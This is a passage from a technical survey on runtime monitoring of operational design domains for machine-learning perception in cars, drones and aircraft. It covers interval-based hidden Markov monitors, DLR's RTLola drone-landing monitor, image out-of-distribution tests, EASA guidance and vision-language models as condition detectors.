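A monitor M is cautious if M(τ) ≥ M*(τ) for every τ. Its risk estimate is never lower than the ideal monitor's, but it may be lower than the true risk. In the ice example, the ideal monitor without a temperature sensor reports 4% even on ice, where the true risk is 60%. A cautious monitor may also report 4% there.

To build a cautious monitor, the researchers learn a hidden Markov model. It describes the system as a set of states that the monitor can't observe directly, with probabilities of moving between states and of producing each observation. The researchers estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, so they store each one as an interval. The monitor then calculates the highest risk that any set of probabilities within the intervals allows. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this risk is at least as high as the ideal monitor's estimate.

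Each interval starts as almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and narrows as data arrive. If the new data are consistent with the current interval, its lower limit L becomes

L′ = (nL + k) / (n + N)

where N is the number of new visits to a state, k is how often the system then moved to a particular next state, and n is the weight of the earlier estimate. The upper limit follows the same formula. Suppose a car on a slippery surface can either regain its grip or skid, and the interval for a skid starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10. After 20 skids in 100 visits, it narrows to 0.18 to 0.27, and the cautious monitor uses 0.27. After one skid in 5 visits, it is still 0.07 to 0.73, and the monitor uses 0.73. An ordinary Markov model would use 0.20 in both cases, although five visits are very little evidence.

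These intervals don't always contain the true value. If the real chance of a skid is 0.28, the probability of seeing 20 or fewer skids in 100 visits is about 1 in 20, and the interval would then be too low. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, provided that the model has the right states. With a finite number of simulations, the monitor will usually be cautious, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

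The conformance test checks where the model is still too vague. For each test sequence, the software calculates the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow. If the two are far apart, it samples more runs near that sequence instead of repeating common situations. On one benchmark with two robots, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On an airport benchmark, it made little difference.

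The benchmarks covered an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, robots that might collide, and the board game snakes and ladders. Whatever the alarm threshold, the interval monitors missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor in all but one benchmark, and their false alarm rates stayed close to the ideal monitor's. A regression and a neural network, both trained directly on observations, were much less accurate. In one robot benchmark, an ordinary hidden Markov model understated the risk for almost half the test sequences, while the interval version almost always overstated it.

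The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers withheld some of the variables. This gave the model the wrong states, so the convergence proof no longer applied. Every monitor's estimates were also far from the ideal on the largest airport models, which had more than 10,000 states. Speed was less of a problem, since an estimate took about 20 milliseconds on a model with 2,161 states.

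The comparison probably favours the interval monitors. Each benchmark is a model with a finite number of states, and in most tests the learning software started with the correct list of states. Nobody has such a list for a camera-based car in traffic. The neural baseline was also a poor match, as Skurka and colleagues acknowledge, because it was designed for systems without random behaviour. The results are good evidence for using intervals instead of single probabilities, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a real vehicle.

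### Describing the known situations instead

Another approach is to catalogue familiar situations and treat any situation that matches no entry as new. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, by Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, proposes such a catalogue for cars that collect data. Experts draw each situation as a diagram with an exact logical meaning. One entry, for example, requires the car to be in the right-hand lane of a two-lane highway with no other car in range.

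The monitor is meant to save storage, since a car with cameras, radar and lidar produces about 5 GB of data a second. The car records only situations that aren't in a catalogue, which starts empty, so at first it records everything. Experts then examine the recordings and add entries for the situations they have enough data on, and the car stops recording those. Saxena and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator with a catalogue of three entries. They show that the monitor's output changes as intended but don't measure its errors.

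Anyone can read an entry and see the reason for the monitor's output, which is hard with a tree of 213 nodes like the one from Cluitmans's second scenario. But novelty and danger are different. Three cars in an unusual but harmless arrangement would be novel, while the empty-highway entry, like Shakeri's motorway ODD, would still match in dense fog. A monitor trained on failures might learn that fog is dangerous even if no one listed it, as long as the simulator includes fog and the monitor has an input that indicates it.

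Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded conditions with a fixed formula. Each recorded point inside the ODD gives nearby conditions a score αᵢ between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The total score is

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

and a condition counts as inside if α reaches a set threshold. If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. When a point known to be outside scores too high, the software shrinks the influence of the recorded points nearby. The same data always produce the same ODD, in whatever order they arrive.

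Christensen and colleagues chose not to use neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, partly because such a detector would need an ODD of its own. The same objection applies to any learned monitor. A tree trained on daytime simulations has no basis for classifying conditions at night, and its output doesn't show this. A fixed formula avoids unpredictable training, but its score measures only how close a condition is to the recorded ones, and the system may still fail in conditions that are close.

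### How many alarms are real

Most windows in normal driving are safe, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one window in 1,000 is an exit, and the monitor detects 99% of exits but raises an alarm in 1% of the other windows. In 100,000 windows, it detects 99 of the 100 exits and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 windows. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

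| Share of windows that are exits | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Its alarms would look almost perfectly reliable in a simulated test set where half the windows are exits from the domain, but about ten in eleven would be false on a road where only 1 in 1,000 windows is an exit. For half the alarms to be real on that road, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms from 1% to about 0.1% of safe windows.

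Whether 9% is good enough depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. By the same reasoning as for Waymo's floods, a response is worthwhile if missing an exit from the domain would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds clearly meets that standard, but stopping in a motorway lane may not.

### From the simulator to the road

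Rare exits also make it hard to measure how many the monitor misses. If the true missed-exit rate is 1%, the chance of testing n independent exits without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the engineers need enough exits to make that chance no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So they need 299 exits with no misses, or 473 if they decide in advance to allow one miss. The exits must also be independent, so 299 windows from the same fog bank count as closer to one exit than to 299.

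Repeatedly refining and retesting a monitor can undermine this calculation. A monitor with a true missed-exit rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If engineers train 50 such monitors in succession and test each on 299 new exits, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. They should therefore use the tests during refinement only to improve the monitor, then test the final version once on simulations they did not use to choose it.

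If independent exits occur once every 1,000 km of driving, collecting 299 on the road takes about 300,000 km, whereas a simulator can generate them in a few hours or days. But the result applies only to exits like those the simulator produces, in the same proportions.

Wrong proportions of conditions in the simulation are the easier problem to fix. Suppose a monitor misses 0.2% of exits caused by rain and 5% of those caused by low sun. If 90% of the simulated exits involve rain and the rest involve low sun, the monitor misses about 0.7% overall and meets a 1% limit. On a road where the two causes are equally common, it misses 2.6%. If engineers measure the miss rate for each condition separately, they can recalculate the overall rate for any mix, but they then need about 299 exits for each condition.

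Simulated sensors are often too good as well. Cluitmans's distance sensors work in every direction, and the monitor calculates the closing speed from two readings a tenth of a second apart. If each reading of a real sensor had a random error of 2 cm, the calculated speed would typically be wrong by √2 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.28 m/s. For a slow-moving car, that error could easily put the calculated speed on the wrong side of one of the tree's limits. Adding realistic noise to the simulation would help, if the engineers know what the real sensors' noise is like.

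No recalculation can account for causes of failure that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator covers 90% of the exits that happen on real roads, and the monitor misses 1% of those but half of the rest, the monitor misses 5.9% of all exits. TaxiNet's skid marks show how such a gap could arise. The simulator included them, so the researchers could find them by watching the aircraft leave the runway. If the simulated runway had been clean, the first monitor might well have passed its test.

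A simulated test is therefore better for rejecting monitors than for approving them. A monitor that misses many exits with clean data and familiar conditions is unlikely to do better on the road, but one that passes must still be shown to work there. Even a good match between simulator and road can deteriorate because the operating environment can change after deployment, as *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) notes.

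A large fleet could cover 300,000 km in a day or two. But to count the times the monitor missed an exit from the operational design domain, the company would also need a reference that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the visibility instruments on some of Waymo's cars.

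## Monitoring the domain of an air taxi's camera

To keep automatically landing air taxis from coming down on people, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a prototype that uses a downward-facing camera and a learned detector to check the landing site. If the detector finds someone, the aircraft has to abort the landing and perhaps go elsewhere. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes the ODD monitor for this detector and the drone flights used to test it. Unlike the monitors trained on simulated failures, this monitor consists mostly of limits that engineers wrote down.

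The researchers set wider limits for the aircraft than for the detector. The aircraft may fly up to 100 m high and at up to 15 m/s, in daylight and good weather. The detector's ODD covers only heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, over marked parts of Cochstedt airfield in Germany. A drone at 80 m can therefore be within the aircraft's limits, but nobody should rely on its detector because it is outside the detector's ODD.

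Each limit protects the quality of the picture. A person seen from 50 m covers about a sixth as many pixels as from 20 m. Speed blurs the image, and tilting the camera changes how people look from above. The airfield is a plain background, while the land around it has trees, cars and houses.

| Sub-monitor | Source of its data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Satellite altitude minus the ground height on a terrain map | 20 to 50 m |
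| Speed | Flight controller | At most 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | The aircraft's attitude | Within 10 degrees of vertical |
| Geofence | Satellite position | Inside the area for the current phase of the flight |
| Image | The camera picture | Similar to the training images |

Software called the safety switch combines the outputs of the sub-monitors. It marks the detector's result as trustworthy only if no sub-monitor rejects the picture, so false alarms add up. If each of the five sub-monitors wrongly rejected 1% of pictures, independently of the others, the switch would wrongly reject almost 5%.

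Glare can't affect the first four sub-monitors because they don't use the camera. But the height and geofence checks both depend on satellite positioning, so one wrong position can cause errors in both. The angle check measures the aircraft's tilt rather than the camera's, so it wouldn't detect a camera that had come loose.

The 20 m limit is awkward for a landing aid because the detector's results no longer count as trustworthy during the last 20 m of the descent. At a descent rate of 2 m/s, the pilot has to notice anyone who walks onto the site during those final ten seconds.

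### Twelve flights at Cochstedt

The researchers flew a six-rotor drone over two landing sites and a group of containers that stood in for buildings, with mannequins in place of people. They made twelve flights in October 2022, all along the same route, and deliberately broke the ODD's limits on several of them.

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the written limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
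| 1 (no mannequins), 2, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too low |
| 7 (stopped after 2 minutes) | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45 degrees | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too low and too fast |
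| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape on the lens | Yes |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. The researchers picked 587 at random and marked the mannequins in them by hand, 684 in all. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half the area the two covered together.

Across all flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the limits for height, speed and angle, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct. The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, at least when the bad ones are as extreme as twice the usual height or a 45-degree tilt. The flights did not test the boundary, which a flight at 55 m would have done.

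These figures measure the detector's accuracy, not how often the monitor raised a false alarm or how long it took to report an exit from the ODD. Even inside its ODD, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. It can process up to 15 pictures a second, so a hovering aircraft gets many chances to find someone. But a person who blends into the concrete in one picture will probably do so in the next.

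The geofence software raised some alarms during the flights. Besides monitoring the permitted areas, it checked whether the drone stayed inside a "tube" around the planned route and reached each waypoint in time. On one flight, it reported that the drone took too long to reach waypoint 4 and never came close enough to waypoint 9. It also correctly reported that the drone left the tube on its way home, but this was harmless because the planned mission had ended.

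The monitor added its results to the video for an operator on the ground. The researchers had not connected it to the autopilot, so an alarm could not change the flight. For an air taxi, they propose a warning light and a count of the pictures the monitor rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot would always be able to see the video.

Torens and colleagues consider missing a person more dangerous than a false detection, since the aircraft might land on that person. A false detection only delays the landing, provided the aircraft has somewhere else to go or enough energy to wait. Someone who caused false detections at several landing sites at once could use up those alternatives.

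### From a written limit to a running monitor

The DLR software uses RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, to check height, speed and angle. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) explains that a specification consists of equations that turn input streams, such as sensor readings, into output streams. A trigger is a condition on these streams that raises an alarm when met.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate the triggers from the written ODD. Engineers enter the limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. For height, the file contains the limits of 20 and 50 m, plus warning limits at 25 and 45 m. A second program converts each of the four into a trigger, for example:

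```
trigger alt < 200.0 "alt lower bound exceeded"
```

The number is 200 instead of 20 because the drone's log gives altitude above sea level, and the example allows 180 m for the ground. Such conversions are easy to get wrong. The log records altitude in millimetres, so without a conversion a normal reading of 220,000 would be far above the upper limit of 230, and the alarm would sound constantly. A fixed allowance also fails on uneven ground. Where the ground is 10 m higher, a drone at an altitude of 205 m is only 15 m above it, but the monitor treats the height as 25 m and raises no alarm. The version that flew avoided this error by using a terrain map.

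The log also contains a second altitude, measured from the smooth ellipsoid used to model the Earth in satellite positioning. In central Germany this differs from altitude above sea level by 40 to 50 m, more than the ODD's whole 30 m altitude range. An engineer still has to match each condition to the right column by hand, and a mistake there can make the monitor wrong even if all its limits are correct.

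RTLola can also require conditions to hold for a set time. The specification below, written for illustration, accepts the detector's results only when height and camera angle have stayed within their limits for one second. Readings arrive every half second, so three in a row must be within the limits.

```
input height: Float64
input angle: Float64

output inside := height >= 20.0 && height <= 50.0
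              && angle >= -10.0 && angle <= 10.0

output steady: Int64 := if inside
    then steady.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + 1
    else 0

trigger steady < 3 "do not rely on person detection"
```

The stream `steady` counts consecutive good readings. The `offset` expression fetches the stream's previous value, or 0 at the start. In this trace, a drone descends at 2 m/s and gusts tilt it twice.

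| Time | Height | Angle | Inside | Steady | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 51.5 m | 3° | No | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 50.5 m | 4° | No | 0 | Yes |
| 1.0 s | 49.5 m | 4° | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 s | 48.5 m | 12° | No | 0 | Yes |
| 2.0 s | 47.5 m | 7° | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2.5 s | 46.5 m | 5° | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 3.0 s | 45.5 m | 4° | Yes | 3 | No |
| 3.5 s | 44.5 m | 11° | No | 0 | Yes |

The alarm returns at the first bad reading but clears only after three good ones, so the longer wait comes before resuming, as it should in Drive Pilot's rain filter. This wait makes the detector available less of the time. After the gust at 3.5 seconds, the detector stays unavailable for at least another 1.5 seconds, during which the drone descends 3 m.

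The specification needs only one earlier value of `steady`, so an engineer can tell before the flight how much memory it will use. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes software that analyses a specification's consistency and resource use, then automatically translates the specification into a monitor on a programmable chip. The researchers developed this monitor for DLR's unmanned aircraft.

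Torens and colleagues checked their generated monitors against logs from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737. The 737's ODD was for a system that detects other aircraft, and it covered altitudes of 10,000 to 15,000 feet and speeds of 300 to 430 mph. A script changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft outside these limits. Such tests can show that the ODD was translated correctly into a monitor, but the limits themselves may still be wrong.

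Some conditions are easy to write into an ODD but hard to measure. Few sensors can distinguish cobblestones from concrete, for example. One remedy is to define a broad term by measurements, such as defining "light rain" as rain below a certain droplet size and rate. Torens and colleagues conclude that the learned component can't be used safely if no sensor can measure a condition. Leaving the condition out of the ODD would only hide the problem, as the missing fog limit does in Shakeri's motorway example.

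### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

The image sub-monitor uses out-of-distribution detection. It reduces each picture to four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey value divided by the maximum of 255, and saturation is the average strength of the colours. For edges, a filter responds to sudden changes between neighbouring pixels, and the software takes the share of pixels where the response is at least 25 out of 255. Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread:

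H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. An evenly grey picture has an entropy of 0. One spread equally over 64 grey values has 6 bits, and the maximum for 256 values is 8 bits, so the software divides H by 8. Low entropy indicates low contrast.

Before the flight, the engineers calculate these four numbers for every training image. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the values of each number. They then set cutoffs beyond which they have too few training images to trust the detector. For example, if only 1% of the training images had a brightness below 0.22, the monitor could reject any darker image.

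Four separate cutoffs can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The DLR researchers therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes account of how the numbers vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x holds the new image's numbers, μ their averages in the training images, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how closely it follows the others. For two numbers with correlation ρ, this becomes

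D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the averages in standard deviations. Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.8, because detailed scenes have more of both. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a D of 1.6. One that is 1.5 above in entropy but 1.5 below in edges has a D of 4.7. A cutoff of 3 would reject only the second image, although each of its numbers is unremarkable alone. A wide range of greys with few edges is typical of a blurred picture.

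On Flight 12, the researchers blurred the images by putting three layers of transparent tape on the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the other flights. But the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any cutoff between those values would have separated all the blurred images from the others. This blur was strong, and a thin film of dust would be a harder test.

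That flight also shows that an image can be inside the written ODD and still look unlike the training images. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with a vertical camera, as the ODD allows, but its pictures were blurred. At 80 m, the drone is outside its ODD and each person covers a quarter as many pixels as at 40 m, but the image test may not detect a problem because the concrete can have its usual brightness, colour and texture. A monitor therefore needs to check both the ODD limits and the images.

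### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario and colleagues used the same four image properties in a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They compared three kinds of monitor, each of which checks a different aspect of the detector's input or output.

- The ODD monitor checks the stated operating conditions. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach cone, which runs from about 5.6 km to 150 m before the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees.
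- The out-of-distribution monitor tests for unfamiliar images, with separate cutoffs for brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.
- The third monitor examines the model's behaviour. During training, the researchers recorded the detector's internal values for correct detections, grouped them and drew a box around the range of each group. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside every box.

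The training data provide another example of how an image can be familiar to a detector but outside the ODD. Of the 12,212 synthetic pictures in the training set, 4,344 came from outside the approach cone, where the designers did not intend the detector to work. A detector trained on all the pictures would have treated such views as familiar. The researchers removed these pictures before training.

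They then tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It made at least one error, either a missed runway or a false detection, in 20.2% of them. The researchers report the share of all images that each monitor rightly rejected, wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted. Those figures also give the error rates among rejected and accepted images:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
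|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors complement one another, because two monitors rarely catch the same error. Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images on which the detector made errors and 39% of those it handled correctly. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of model behaviour did much better than chance on these ordinary images.

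The written limits probably made a larger difference in the DLR result because the DLR drone flew far beyond them, whereas many views just outside the approach cone may be as easy for the detector as those inside it. The image test also seems to have been too strict. Even if the cutoffs excluded 1% of the training images at each end of all four properties, they would exclude at most 8% of those images, but the monitor rejected 19% of the test images. The 22 runways in the training images probably don't cover the normal variety of runways.

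The second experiment added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise to the same images, at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes. The table gives some results for the test of unfamiliar images.

| Change to the image | Images with a detector error | Images rejected | Images with an error that the monitor accepted |
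|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 15% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 1% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 33% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 72% | 12% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 0% |

The monitor accepted no errors under heavy noise because it rejected every image. In heavy fog it rejected almost every image, although the detector was right in 71% of them. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable for a failing sensor, but fog can cover an airport all morning. Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the detector's errors, yet the monitor rejected no more images than before.

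The monitor of model behaviour caught only about 6% of the errors under heavy noise. It checks the detector's output, so it may have had nothing to check when the detector missed the runway completely. The researchers therefore recommend checking the operating conditions first, then the image, and using the model behaviour monitor for problems the first two checks miss.

The fog results also show that the software checked only part of the written ODD. The written ODD requires clear daylight and excludes fog and rain, but the image data contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only the approach cone. It therefore could not detect fog as an exit from the ODD, and only the other two monitors could respond to it. In heavy fog, the monitor of model behaviour rejected only 17% of the images, while the image test rejected 95%.

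### European guidance in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to monitor both the written limits and how familiar the data is. Its definition of an ODD for a learned component includes the range of each condition, its distribution (how often different values occur), and dependencies between conditions. The DLR limits leave out these dependencies, although they would make sense for motion blur, which depends on speed divided by height. The ground moves through the picture as fast at 10 m/s from 20 m as at 25 m/s from 50 m. A more precise ODD could therefore lower the speed limit near the ground.

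EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of 2024, sets out the objectives that Torens and colleagues apply to their drone. Developers should define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole aircraft. The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified ranges and distributions, and whether its outputs meet limits for performance and confidence. It should also record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards, and warn the user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

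If these measures leave too much risk, EASA expects another layer of protection that can switch off the learned component and hand its task to a recovery system. The protective layers should be independent of each other. The DLR prototype ran the detector and the monitor on the same computer, because the researchers were studying the effect of filtering and left hardware independence for later. The researchers also ask whether a component may resume after an exit. If one bad picture switched it off for the rest of the flight, it would rarely be available, but frequent switching would confuse the pilot.

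None of this was binding law in September, when EASA (2026) described its plans to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The concept papers are guidance. A draft of Issue 03, published on 3 June, extends them to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August.

EASA took a step towards law in November 2025, when it published a separate document, NPA 2025-07. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. EASA intends them to apply first in the areas of aviation that the Act names and possibly in others later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements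 for particular domains of aviation.

The monitoring objectives don't specify an acceptable detection delay or rate of missed exits, so a developer has to propose and justify both. The runway experiment suggests that this will be difficult. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. Even with all three monitors running, the detector was wrong in about one in six of the images they accepted.

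## Vision-language models and the problem of a monitor that relies on perception

The ODD monitor in the runway experiment couldn't report fog as an exit because its data didn't include the weather. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text, could in principle check the same camera picture for fog and every other visible condition. Engineers could change the list of conditions by editing a prompt, without training a new detector for each condition.

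Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this idea with four general models not trained for the task. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Volkswagen, but the paper doesn't speak for the company. They collected 2,320 public images, ten for each of 232 conditions. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already handle those. The "trigger conditions" in the table are features of the surroundings that can disturb a driving system, such as a sign that is hard to read. The figures are recall, the share of images for which the model named the right condition.

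| Group | Conditions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 55 | 68% | 72% | 62% | 46% |
| Scenery | 96 | 74% | 75% | 68% | 51% |
| Signs | 27 | 74% | 72% | 67% | 57% |
| Trigger conditions | 42 | 69% | 72% | 65% | 26% |
| Weather | 12 | 72% | 69% | 77% | 32% |
| All | 232 | 72% | 73% | 67% | 45% |

Maverick had trouble with rare markings and small patches of road damage, and Molmo had trouble with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The researchers suggest preferring GPT-4o to Gemini where bad weather matters most, but the weather group has only 120 images, so the two models' results differ by about four images.

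Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 73% too low for a model to monitor the ODD on board by itself. They recommend offline uses, such as checking a route in advance, where a person can catch the mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test was easier than driving, since the researchers chose pictures that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight.

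The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because each picture had only one label even if it showed several conditions. A second test, on a public set of street images with coarser categories such as roads and buildings, did measure them. Gemini found 98% of the labelled elements, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. In an ODD monitor, each wrong detection could cause a needless stop.

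### How the prompt changed the result

When given all 232 labels in one list, GPT-4o found 40% of the conditions. Recall rose to 59% when the researchers queried the model five times per image, each time as a different "expert" with its own part of the list. Adding definitions and step-by-step instructions raised recall to 73%. The weather expert, for example, had to look for precipitation or reduced visibility, then identify the type, then judge the intensity.

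For each image, the best method needs about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and five copies of the image, while the plain list needs about 1,400 tokens and one copy. Ünal and colleagues give no running times.

Some prompts lowered recall. In one, the model first identified the type of road and could then choose only conditions that fit it, so a mistake about the road could rule out the right answer. Recall fell to 22%. In another, the model had to check its own answers against the picture, and recall fell from 40% to 36%. The check may also have removed some false labels, but this test didn't count those.

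### Weather and road surface in unfamiliar pictures

Much smaller models trained for the task can do better. In *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) built networks that recognise 12 attributes, including weather type, visibility, glare, wet or snowy ground and water on the windscreen. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

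The best network averaged 0.99 on test images from the researchers' own collection. Its scores for weather type on three outside collections were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98. Some errors came from differences in labelling, such as whether fog with rain counts as fog. The researchers found no established outside collections for testing the other attributes, so the good scores for glare and wet ground apply only to images like those in training. Their smallest networks handle 25 to 30 images a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

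Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) found a larger drop in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*. They trained four networks mostly on general weather photographs, then tested them on street scenes. Average accuracy over five kinds of weather fell from about 94% to between 58% and 74%. They then adapted the networks with unlabelled street images, adjusting each until a second network had difficulty telling which collection an image came from.

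| Network | All five kinds, before and after | Fog, before and after | Clear, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68%, 85% | 91%, 100% | 44%, 64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74%, 84% | 94%, 98% | 78%, 64% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 62%, 79% | 70%, 96% | 64%, 50% |
| VGG16 | 58%, 83% | 74%, 100% | 59%, 64% |

The adapted networks rarely missed fog, but they gave at least 36% of the clear images a bad-weather label. If the ODD allowed only clear weather, a monitor that acted on single images would raise a false alarm on more than a third of the clear ones. Accuracy in clear weather fell by 14 percentage points in two of the four networks, although Maghsoumi and colleagues write that adaptation preserved it. They also used accuracy on the labelled street images to decide when to stop training, which probably inflated the results.

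General vision-language models can make the opposite mistake. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters recognised every snowy scene and over 90% of clear ones, but it classified some rainy scenes as clear when the signs of rain were faint. If a system's ODD excludes rain, a monitor that makes this error will not detect that the system has left its ODD.

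Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, used a newer model of similar size to set a simulated car's limits. Without special training, the model identified the road surface in 84% of images, the weather in 57%, day or night in 98% and the street lighting in 77%. It got all four right in 43% of images. This would have been 36% if the mistakes had been independent, so the mistakes tended to occur in the same images. Training on the simulator's images raised the share with all four right to 98%, but the test images came from the same simulator.

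The trained model takes 1.2 seconds to process each picture, and the car runs it every 2 seconds. If the road turns wet just after one picture is taken, the first answer based on the wet road can arrive 3.2 seconds later. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 80 m in that time. The steering and braking software runs 20 times a second without waiting for the model, within the limits set by its latest answer.

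Yang and colleagues' car completed all 54 simulated runs behind a braking vehicle. A version that always assumed dry, clear conditions completed only half of its runs on snow. Correct information about the road is valuable even when it arrives slowly, but these runs don't show how often the model would be correct on real roads.

### A monitor with a domain of its own

A monitor that looks for fog in camera images has its own operating domain, just as the monitors trained in simulation do. That domain is perhaps daylight, a clean lens and roads like those in its training data, and a report of "no fog" is trustworthy only inside it.

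Engineers could add another model to judge whether the picture is suitable for the fog monitor. But that model also learned from pictures, so someone has to establish where it works, and the same is true of any further model. Simple rules don't avoid the problem if they rely on perception. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, traditional safety monitors often rest on the assumption that perception is reliable. For instance, a rule to brake when the gap falls below 30 m does nothing if the system hasn't detected the vehicle ahead.

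A second perception model can make the chance of an undetected failure low enough if it usually works when the first one fails. Engineers accept other instruments on the same basis, without an endless series of checks. A thermometer also works only within certain limits, as would a second thermometer used to check it. If the need to check the monitor ruled out camera-based monitoring, it would rule out thermometers too.

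Let p be the probability that perception fails in a given case, and m the probability that the monitor misses the problem when perception has failed. Then

P(both fail) = p × m

If perception fails in 1 in 100 cases and the monitor independently misses 1 in 100, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases. If the monitor instead misses half of the cases in which perception fails, both fail in 1 in 200.

| Share of perception failures that the monitor misses | Both fail | Joint failures in a million cases |
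|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Separate tests of the two components can't distinguish these rows. In each row, perception could fail in 1% of all cases and the monitor could wrongly report "inside" in 1% of all cases. The rows differ only in how many of those cases coincide.

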